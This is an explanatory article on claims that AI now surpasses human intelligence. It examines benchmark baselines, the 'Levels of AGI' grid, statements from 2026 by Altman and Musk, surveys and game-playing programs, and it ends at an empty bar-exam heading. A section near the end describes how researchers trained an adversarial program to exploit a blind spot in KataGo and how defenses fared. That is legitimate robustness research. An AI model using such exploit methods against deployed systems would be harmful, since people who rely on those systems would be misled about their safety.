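# Claims that AI already exceeds human intelligence and thinks at superhuman speed, and how to assess them

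## What it means to say that AI surpasses humans

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks on which people use their intelligence, such as playing chess, proving theorems and writing software. People have compared such systems with themselves from the start. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. In 2026 researchers and heads of AI companies began to say that AI is already smarter than almost everyone, or than the best scientists, and that it produces complex ideas far faster than people can. Most of them meant language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a language model as learning from very large amounts of text to predict the next word in a sequence.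 Translating, summarizing and answering questions are all forms of this task, because a good answer is a plausible continuation of the question. Developers then train the model further on conversations and on problems with known answers.

People who say that AI is smarter than humans may mean that a program beats the world champion at Go, that a model outscores the average candidate in a law exam, that it does in a minute what takes an analyst a day, that ten thousand copies of it can work on one problem at once, or that it proved a theorem nobody else could prove. Any of these can be true while the rest are false. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three hidden choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Whether AI meets that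 description depends mostly on those choices, and people who repeat the phrase seldom state them.

### One task or nearly all tasks

An AI system has narrow superiority if it outperforms people at one defined task or in one field, and general superiority if it outperforms them at nearly all intellectual tasks. Pocket calculators have had narrow superiority in arithmetic for decades, but people don't generally consider them rivals to human intelligence.

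Skill at one task is much weaker evidence of general ability in a language model than in a person. People's abilities tend to go together, so someone who can prove hard theorems can usually also follow a contract, plan a trip and notice that a colleague has misunderstood the question. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which an AI assistant substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Researchers call this uneven profile of abilities "jagged". Small changes in the wording, length or layout of a request can also turn a success into a failure, in ways that the user can hardly foresee.

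A language model can have jagged abilities and still be broader than a chess program. The same model writes essays, code and proofs, and this breadth is new. However, while one well-run test can establish narrow superiority, a claim of general superiority needs good results across a wide range of tasks, including dull ones that no one turns into contests. A few odd failures would not refute the general claim, since "nearly all" allows for them, but failure at something most people find easy would count heavily against it.

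### Better than whom

The same test result can show an AI surpassing humans or falling short of them, depending on the comparison group, meaning the people it is measured against. Four groups recur in public discussion: average adults, trained professionals, the best individual, and a whole field working together. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI solves 70 of the 100 chemistry problems on a test.

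| Comparison group | Problems solved | Verdict on the AI's 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average adults | 12 | Far ahead |
| Trained chemists (median) | 55 | Ahead |
| Best individual chemist | 83 | Behind |
| The whole field, each problem going to whoever knows it best | 98 | Far behind |

A newspaper could accurately report this as either "AI beats humans at chemistry" or "AI still trails top chemists". People often leave out the last row, although it is the natural comparison for research. An open problem in mathematics, for example, is one that the whole field has left unsolved, though how hard the field has tried varies a great deal. A model that knows more than any one chemist may still know less than all chemists combined.

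Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system with broad human-level ability, differ on which humans to compare AI with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard, while one of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires better performance than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

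Once a group is named, researchers have to test it, normally with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which they use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark under stated conditions. Weak baselines have produced "superhuman" results before. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the benchmarks on which language systems had overtaken people. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten natural language understanding (NLU) tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six. However, the systems had answered every test question, while the people had answered only a sample, which for one task was 3 percent of the questions. Many of the people were online pieceworkers, and for one task their average pay was $3.60 an hour. On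 a reading task with only two possible answers, the human error rate was 18.2 percent, which suggests carelessness or bad questions more than a limit of human reading.

Some of the questions were bad. One asked whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage described shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key listed "true". A system that has picked up accidental patterns in the data may gain a point here that a careful reader loses. The systems in that study are long out of date, but a poor baseline can give later systems the same kind of advantage.

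Several groups have since written down what a proper baseline needs. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks for a human baseline only if the makers state the human score and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, also calls for the statistical uncertainty of the human score and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, makes the most demanding proposal. It calls for a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. Such a baseline would settle at most the first two rows of a table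 like the one above. Burnell and colleagues concede that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, so even a score above 99 percent of the sample would need further scrutiny.

### Faster, more numerous or deeper

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a different set of distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked in what ways an intellect could greatly exceed people in virtually every field. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his three answers.

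A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, quotes Bostrom's illustration of a mind running a million times faster than ours, which would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves with more of them or better organization. Companies and academic fields are modest examples. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do, however long they take, just as no amount of extra time would let a chimpanzee follow a proof. Bostrom compares this difference to the one between other animals and humans.

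With language models, it is easy to confuse speed with the number of copies running. A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and its generation speed is the number of tokens that one running copy writes per second. Parallel work means running many copies on one problem at the same time, which adds copies without making each one faster. Each copy is often an agent, meaning that the model runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, so that it can act, see the result and continue. Customers and scientists notice elapsed time, the clock time from the start of a job to a usable, checked result.

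Working faster, adding workers and having better ideas are different advantages, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours, of which 80 can be divided among workers and 20 are spent on steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand workers at human speed need 20 hours for the dependent steps and about five minutes for the rest. One worker ten times as fast finishes the whole job sooner, in 10 hours, because extra workers can't shorten the dependent steps. If an expert then takes three weeks to check the result, both methods take about three weeks, and the difference between them hardly matters. If a step needs an idea that none of the workers can have, neither method finishes the job.

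For this reason, evidence of one kind of superiority is poor evidence of another. Generating text quickly counts toward speed superintelligence, Bostrom's first kind, only if the text is as good as a person's. Under the definition in Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Speed superintelligence*, such a system must be able to do what a typical human mind can do. Fast hardware is not conclusive evidence either. By Bostrom's figures, electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons, but a language model carries out an enormous number of elementary operations for every token. Nobody knows in general how much additional minds contribute to collective work. In the discussion under the reading-group summary, one participant claimed from unpublished counts that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and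 he blamed the organization of science. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and one of them admitted that he knew of no readily available evidence for deciding between the explanations.

Quality is the hardest of the three to establish. When an AI solves a problem that had defeated people, it may have thought in a way people can't, but it may equally have made a thousand attempts at something a patient specialist could have done with enough hours. If experts find only familiar methods in the solution, persistence is the simpler explanation, though a new combination of familiar methods can also be a real advance. The concept is also vague. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from the effective altruism community, objects that Bostrom says too little about what intelligence is.

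Bostrom thought the three kinds would eventually converge, because a fast enough mind, or a large enough group of minds, could work out how to build a deeper one. Each kind can therefore indirectly do whatever the others do. He may be right about the long run, but that doesn't justify crediting a fast system today with depth.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

The best-known attempt to make such claims exact, also from Google DeepMind, is "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It rates an AI system on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is the share of people whom the system matches or beats at a task. Generality is the range of tasks on which it does so, rated only as narrow or general. From performance level 2 upward, the system is compared with adults who have the skill in question. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who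 are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Online crowdwork by people |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and Gemini as of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
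| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this cell is "artificial superintelligence") |

The placements date from September 2023 and are approximate. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. Morris and colleagues judged the language models of that year Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, and therefore put them at level 1. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is at level 5 in the narrow column because it does this one job better than the world's top scientists. The word "superhuman" can mean better than humans at one task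 or at most cognitive tasks, and the grid distinguishes the two.

The grid's weakest part is its general column. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in it, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expect the proportion to be very high but below 100 percent, since people's abilities are uneven too, and they offer no benchmark. Without one, two informed people can place the same system on different levels and have no way to settle who is right. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, take up the grid with some approval but grade generality in several steps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that Morris and colleagues treat generality as a yes-or-no property, when systems master anything from a single task to a very wide range. The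 objection seems right, and it matters more as more systems fall between those extremes.

An AI's percentile on the performance scale depends on who counts as skilled. An AI might handle a certain kind of problem in number theory better than everyone except 100 specialists. It would be at the 99.9th percentile (Exceptional) among 100,000 people with a mathematics degree, but at the 50th (Competent) among the 200 people who work on such problems. Google DeepMind's follow-up, by Burnell and colleagues, uses a sample of the general adult population as its baseline, so its 99th percentile is a far lower bar than the grid's. Level 5 compares the AI with each person individually, not with a field working together, and the grid has no axis for speed or the number of copies.

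Morris and colleagues, who created the grid, worked at Google. Aguilera Briones argues that a criterion is weaker as a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict, though that doesn't make it false. AI companies raise money on the promise of AGI, and their definitions help determine when someone may announce its arrival. Still, the grid gave the models of 2023, including Google's, the lowest grade available to an AI.

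### Scores and abilities

A score records performance on particular tasks on a particular occasion, but most people who cite one are interested in an ability that should carry over to new tasks. As Kearns puts it, users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a mathematics benchmark. Psychologists have long used the term "construct validity" for the connection between a test and the ability it is meant to measure. Under the definition used in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a test has construct validity if it measures the phenomenon that its makers intend it to measure.

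A model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The questions and answers may have been in its training data, which researchers call contamination, and then a high score reflects memory. Kearns also points to studies in which trivial changes to arithmetic problems, such as renaming the people in them, changed the scores drastically. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) provides more recent evidence, even though it defends language models against the charge of mere imitation. It tested models on tasks in invented languages. Models with strong results on established tests of reasoning and language had difficulty with these tasks, and the paper concludes that at least some of the established tests probably do not require the ability they are supposed to measure. One could object that puzzles in invented languages require some other ability. The paper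 answers that grasping a pattern through its meaning is a necessary part of many things commonly called reasoning, which is plausible but depends on a view of what reasoning is.

It is also not always clear how much of a score is due to the model itself. During a test, a model usually runs in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and the same model can score very differently in two harnesses. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for such a difference to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, since that is what people will use, but they warn that giving a model a search engine turns a test of what it remembers about history into a test of how well it searches.

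For some purposes, the gap between a system's score and its ability doesn't matter. Mathematicians can use a correct proof without deciding whether the program that produced it reasons, and Morris and colleagues deliberately define their levels by what a system can do, not how it does it. The gap matters when someone uses the proof to support a claim about the program's intelligence.

Mathematics has the further advantage that a computer can check proofs without relying on a human referee. A person or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The computer rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the axioms, definitions and results already established. If the proof passes, there is very little doubt that the statement, as written in Lean, has been proved. People still have to judge whether that statement matches what mathematicians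 meant, and whether the result is new or valuable.

### Five questions

Most disputes about whether an AI has surpassed people come down to a disagreement over one of five questions.

1. *Better than whom?* Here it helps to ask whether anyone tested the comparison group at all. Sometimes the "human level" in a headline is an estimate, or the score of a handful of colleagues.
2. *At what?* The task as the AI received it may be tidier than the task that people do under the same name. A diagnosis from a written case summary leaves out the conversation with the patient.
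3. *Measured and checked how?* An answer key, a panel of judges, a proof in Lean and a company's own announcement deserve different degrees of trust.
4. *With what human help?* Somebody chose the problem, and perhaps chose it because it suited the machine. People may also have supplied hints, thrown away failed attempts or rewritten the result before anyone else saw it.
5. *At what cost in time and money?* *Superintelligence Reading Group*, from the same series of discussions of Bostrom's book, points out that "human-level" can mean as good as a person at any price, or as good as a person at a person's price. Time has the same ambiguity. An answer that arrives in a minute after a month of preparation took a month, unless the preparation also serves for the next thousand questions.

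## The statements of 2026 and how they were reported

Joshua Achiam, Sam Altman and Elon Musk made the best-known versions of the claim in the second half of 2026. They compared AI with different groups of people and hedged to very different degrees, and others left out much of the hedging when they repeated the statements.

### What Achiam, Altman and Musk claimed

Achiam, who works at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was the most cautious. On 22 July he claimed that there is "some real sense" in which frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) is smarter than almost everyone. The claim is true if AI is smarter in even one respect that matters, and a model that can answer questions on tax law, organic chemistry and Byzantine history in one sitting probably meets that standard by breadth of knowledge alone. "Almost everyone" also leaves room for specialists who know their own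 subject better. OpenAI sells such models and benefits when people think they are brilliant, but the claim as he worded it is modest.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went much further on 2 November at Adipec, an energy industry conference in Abu Dhabi. The fullest quotation is in *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026), a story by the Turkish news agency Anadolu carried by The Express Tribune. Altman said that in January AI had still been mostly behind "our smartest scientist", but that now "it's mostly smarter than them". He added that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts of" white-collar jobs, and insisted that people must stay in control of the future. As evidence he cited a run in which 10,000 agents worked for about four days. *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (Gnana, 2026), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, reports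 that this claim could not immediately be verified.

His assessment had risen quickly. In October 2025, he credited OpenAI's model GPT-5 with "very small but real scientific breakthroughs", as quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI will be smarter than humans* (2025). In June 2026, he told an audience at Stanford that language models had surpassed human intelligence in some areas. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he made an exception for very long tasks that require good judgment, at which the models "seem much worse than people". This is a large exception when comparing AI with scientists, because a good part of a leading scientist's work is deciding which problem deserves the next five years and when to abandon an approach that isn't working. Either the models improved a great deal at such work between June and November, or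 the word "mostly" must allow for this exception.

Altman was also speaking to customers, and anyone deciding whether to buy OpenAI's products would have reason to care whether they outthink top scientists. During the conference OpenAI announced partnerships with the Emirati technology group G42 and with Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. Khaleej Times' *Humans must remain in control of AI, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Adnoc will be the first energy company to deploy a product called OpenAI Frontier, and that the partnership covers field development, well management and commercial operations.

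Even so, Altman did not claim that superintelligence had arrived. Four weeks later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That wording suggests they did not think they had already built it.

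On 22 November, Elon Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and greatly speeds up technological change. According to El Cronista (2026), Musk was answering a joke by the commentator Liv Boeree about the Riemann hypothesis, two days after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof produced with its model Claude. Musk did not say which model he considered superintelligent, and his post offered no specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that fully self-driving cars still don't exist.

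Musk's earlier claims were more careful. In July 2025, as reported in Dnes.bg's *Мъск*, he wrote that AI was already much smarter than most people but not yet smarter than all people at everything. In July 2026, according to Ekonomist's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, he still expected AI to take about five years to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined. His November post doesn't strictly contradict this forecast, since a system could outdo every individual and still fall short of humanity as a whole. But "superintelligence" in the post would then mean something considerably weaker than what he had forecast, and he didn't explain the difference.

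Musk's commercial interest is less direct than Altman's. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) describes him as "heavily invested in the AI business", and he founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. The proof that prompted his post came from a competitor, so he was promoting the industry more than his own product.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a similar claim on the same day, citing the proof as evidence that machines are becoming smarter than the world's best experts. According to Mint's summary of his post, he thought intelligence was no longer the main obstacle to surpassing humans across different fields, and that the remaining problems were specialized knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation. But a result in one branch of mathematics is at most evidence of narrow superiority, and Wang's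 list of what is still missing includes much of what makes someone an expert.

### Altman's sentence in the press

Several outlets shortened or sharpened Altman's sentence within two days. The two Emirati newspapers put human control in their headlines and left the scientists out. Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, ran a text almost identical to the Anadolu story. In the United States, the technology site Futurism published a mocking article, *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human* (Landymore, 2026). Outlets elsewhere then retold it, including 24 Канал in Ukraine (*Сэм Альтман убежден, что искусственный интеллект превзошел самых умных ученых мира*) and Dir.bg in Bulgaria (*Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*).

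| Report | Where | Wording (translated where necessary) | Treatment of "mostly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnana, The National | Headline | "'No room for debate' over human control of AI" | Headline omits the claim |
| Khaleej Times | Headline | "Humans must remain in control of AI" | Headline omits the claim |
| The Express Tribune | First sentence | "mostly smarter than the brightest scientists" | Kept |
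| Daily Sabah | First sentence | "smarter than the brightest scientists" | Dropped |
| Landymore, Futurism | Headline | "Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human Scientists" | Dropped |
| Dir.bg | Headline | "already smarter than the best scientists" | Dropped |
| 24 Канал | First sentence | AI "has definitively surpassed" the most talented scientists | Replaced by "definitively" |

The Express Tribune and Daily Sabah versions are worded differently, and it is unclear whether Anadolu or an editor at one of the newspapers made the change. The top of the Daily Sabah story attributes a stronger claim to Altman than he made, but both newspapers print his full sentence, including the qualification, a little further down.

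24 Канал's article opens by stating as fact that AI has definitively surpassed the most talented scientists, and attributes the claim to Altman only in the next sentence. The site was retelling a Futurism article whose writer didn't believe the claim. The criticism appears several paragraphs later.

Futurism's article begins with ridicule. The headline describes Altman as "crowing", the line beneath it is "Sure, Sam.", and Landymore introduces such claims as a "funny marketing strategy". He is right that Altman had something to sell, but that doesn't make the claim false. Landymore also recalls that people routinely mocked OpenAI in 2025 for crediting GPT-5 with "PhD-level" intelligence. He then concedes that in 2026 the description "actually appeared to come true, sort of", because of the company's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations. This concession deserved more attention than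 the jokes, since it suggests that the mockery in 2025 is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

According to Dir.bg, Futurism's more substantial objection was that OpenAI's published proofs seem technically correct but are so hard to follow that researchers may need years to analyze them. That makes the proofs less useful, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is smarter than scientists, because even a nearly unreadable proof can be one that no scientist could have found.

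Headlines had dropped Altman's qualifiers before. In June 2025 he wrote on his blog that existing systems were smarter than people in many respects. Euro2day headlined *Άλτμαν*, its Greek report on the post, with the claim that AI has already surpassed humans. Headlines have to be short, and "mostly" or "in many respects" looks like padding to anyone trying to save space, but removing those words turned claims of partial superiority into claims of complete superiority.

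### Five questions about Altman's sentence

The sentence is still unclear with "mostly" restored. Altman sets an ambitious standard by comparing AI with the best individual. But nobody has tested "our smartest scientist", and there may be no such person, because the best virologist and the best number theorist are smart at different things. A model could be called mostly smarter than both if it beat the virologist at number theory and the number theorist at virology, even if it lost to each of them in their own field. Futurism's transcript has "scientists" in the plural, which makes the comparison group larger but no better defined.

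Altman did not specify which tasks he meant by "smart", and "mostly" could mean on most tasks, on most occasions, or compared with most leading scientists. Dir.bg translated it as "in most cases", which is a reasonable guess at what he meant.

The most damaging question is *how anyone measured and checked it*, because Altman's sentence describes a change. To show that AI was behind in January and ahead in November, he would need two measurements, or at least one test that a scientist would have won in January and lost in November. Altman offered neither. Dir.bg reports that he gave no concrete evidence, which is slightly unfair because he did cite an agent run, but a single unverified example can't show where AI stands on most scientific work.

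OpenAI's proposal of 30 November doesn't fill the gap either. It recommends perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity can help rank models. To place a scientist on the same scale, someone would have to show that predicting text well correlates with doing science well, in both people and models.

It is unclear from the sentence how much *human help* the model gets, since the scientist could be competing against a model working alone or against one with a team of OpenAI researchers choosing its problems. The agent run gives partial information on *cost and time*, because its size and duration were stated but its price was not. It is also evidence for a different kind of superiority from the one he claimed, since it shows what ten thousand copies can do together in four days, whereas "smarter than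 our smartest scientist" sounds like a comparison between one mind and another.

Altman may still be right, but no experiment would settle the question until he said which tasks he had in mind. Without that, two people who agreed on every fact about OpenAI's models could disagree about whether his sentence is true.

### How many people believe it

Surveys of the public have the same difficulty, because the result depends heavily on whom the respondents are asked to compare AI with.

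The most quoted figure comes from a survey that Elon University in North Carolina ran on 21–23 January 2025. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models*, 49 percent of language model users thought the models they used were smarter than they were, including 26 percent who thought the models were "a lot smarter". Another 18 percent thought the models were as smart as they were. The website FavTutor gives the sample as 500 people.

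The Decoder's headline, *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are*, also exaggerates this result by applying it to all adults. The result covers only LLM users, as the caption of the article's own chart correctly states. Elon University's *Survey* puts users at 52 percent of American adults, so the users who considered AI smarter than themselves would make up about a quarter of all adults. The figure doesn't show what the other 48 percent thought.

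MWS AI, a company that sells AI services, surveyed 1,100 adults in Russia and published the results in May 2026. CNews' *MWS AI* (2026) reports that 54 percent considered AI smarter than themselves (41 percent slightly, 13 percent considerably), 29 percent thought themselves smarter, and 17 percent saw no difference. The share who considered AI smarter was 64 percent among 18- to 24-year-olds and 44 percent among those over 65.

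The company also asked how AI compares with people at practical tasks, and the answers were much less favorable to AI. Only 4 percent thought AI was already much better, 34 percent considered it roughly equal at everything, 41 percent thought it was better only at certain tasks, and 19 percent thought people were still ahead. Many respondents evidently believe that AI is smarter than they are but not that it has overtaken people in general. These views are consistent, just as someone can think a good doctor is smarter than they are without thinking the doctor is smarter than people in general.

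American answers vary even more with the comparison group. In 2026, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* asked whether AI is better or worse at thinking than various kinds of people. These are the margins by which "better" exceeded "worse":

| Compared with | Margin for AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The average toddler | 45 |
| The average elementary school student | 40 |
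| The average high school student | 27 |
| Republicans | 15 |
| Democrats | 13 |
| Humans | 4 |
| The average computer programmer | 2 |
| The average college professor | 1 |

Most of this ranking is sensible, but the results for the parties show that some respondents were expressing a view of the other party rather than a judgment of AI. According to YouGov, Democrats are much more likely to say AI is smarter than Republicans than to say it is smarter than Democrats, and Republicans do the reverse.

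Other wordings produce more skeptical answers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* reports that a plurality of 43 percent believe AI cannot reason better than humans. A question in a dataset published by Our World in Data (2026) uses the statement that "most robots" have already developed higher intelligence than humans, and people may think of walking machines rather than chatbots when they answer.

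Respondents also differ in how much they know about the systems they are judging. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that most Americans knew a moderate amount about current AI capabilities, and that just under half could accurately assess whether AI can deceive people. Questions about particular tasks are easier to answer from experience. Gallup (2026) asked Americans whether AI does various jobs better or worse than people. The share who rated AI higher had grown for only one job, helping students with homework, from 26 to 29 percent.

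## Chess, Go and professional exams

Machines have surpassed people most clearly at board games. The rules settle who has won, both sides play the same game, and strong players try hard because their reputation and often prize money are at stake. Researchers who test AI on exams and benchmarks can seldom say that the people they compare it with are as skilled and motivated.

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games (a win earns one point and a draw half a point). Such a narrow win in one short match was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player, but later programs were clearly stronger than the best human players. Programs took almost two decades longer to beat top players at Go, in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat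 Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts that AlphaGo lost the fourth game because it made a mistake after Lee's 78th move, which it had not predicted.

### How far ahead the programs are

Chess players express their strength as an Elo rating, a number that goes up when they do better than expected and down when they do worse. The difference between two ratings predicts the result:

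Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Suppose a program is rated 3,600 and a person is rated 2,800, about the level of the world's best human players. The person's rating minus the program's is −800, so the exponent is −2 and the program's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over 100 games it would score about 99 points, for example with 98 wins and 2 draws.

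This figure illustrates the formula and doesn't measure the real gap, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs and people earn theirs against other people. A rating is meaningful only within its own pool. Adding 500 points to every chess program's rating wouldn't change any predictions about games between programs, but it would make them seem much further ahead of people. Only games between people and programs can show the size of the gap, and few strong players still play such games.

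Go players can measure the gap more directly with a handicap, which lets the weaker side start with extra stones on the board. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games with a two-stone handicap against KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. He lost the first game and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) omits the handicap from its headline but explains it in the article. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, values the two stones at about 18 points and quotes Shin as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

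The match showed that the best human is weaker than KataGo by about two stones. Shin did better than many had expected, as some analysts had thought he might need six. But the match was only three games, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. The size of the gap also depends on how much time the program has. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo had a limit of 20 seconds, in which it can reportedly consider 26,000 variations.

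### A blind spot in a superhuman program

KataGo also has a serious weakness that people didn't find in the three years after its release. Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered it by training a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

KataGo had learned Go by playing against itself. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When choosing a move, it could run KataGo's neural network to predict the reply, but it couldn't see the network's internal numbers. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning often enough.

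The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues blocked this method and trained a new attacker, which found a more robust one: it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

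KataGo's lookahead is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, yet the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games at that setting. Even at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

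By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3 percent corresponds to a lead of about 620 rating points. That should make the attacker far stronger than any human, but it is a terrible Go player. *Human games*, the researchers' published record of their matches, shows that Tony Wang, a member of the research team and a Go novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beat the attacker. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle because the formula assumes that a single number captures a player's strength.

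Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, then studied the attacker's games and copied its method. Without computer help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on a popular Go server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone.

Vice concluded that Go programs are less sophisticated than people had believed. It describes Pelrine as an amateur one level below the top amateur rank, while *Human games* calls him an expert. Both descriptions are fair, but "amateur" in a headline suggests a casual player and hides how much help he had. Another program had to play more than a million games to find the weakness before he could exploit it. The result is therefore good evidence that a person can learn the trick once it is known, though weak evidence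 that anyone could beat KataGo unaided.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again with a slightly different version of the same trick. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models, in case the old design caused the weakness.

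| Defense | Win rate of an attacker trained against it | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97.3% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, with more training (May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. However, none of the defenses held against every new attacker, and nearly all the attacks that worked reliably still used rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play causes the problem. A program that plays only itself may rarely see such positions and so learn little about handling them.

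KataGo is superhuman in the kinds of positions that normally arise. Its average strength doesn't show how bad its worst mistakes are, and an opponent who knows about those mistakes can steer the game toward them. Average strength matters to someone who wants a good analysis of yesterday's game, but a bank that uses AI to detect fraud has to worry about the worst case, because criminals will look for it. Wang and colleagues point out that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates do not apply to other systems.

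Unlike human players, KataGo does not learn between games. Pelrine beat it 14 times with essentially the same trick, which a professional would presumably have noticed by the third game. Even after its developers retrained it on thousands of examples, KataGo still mishandled variants that amateurs easily learn to defend against. One could still object that the test is unfair to KataGo, because nobody can freeze a copy of Shin Jin-seo and play a million games against him to look for a blind spot, and he might have one too.

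Even a flawless Go program would be superior only at Go, and its skill would not carry over to language models. *Beyond Accuracy* tested several language models on pairs of chess positions that should receive equivalent evaluations. Every model often gave the two positions evaluations more than three pawns apart, a difference that is usually enough to decide a game. The best-known comparisons between language models and people come from exams.

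### GPT-4 and the bar exam

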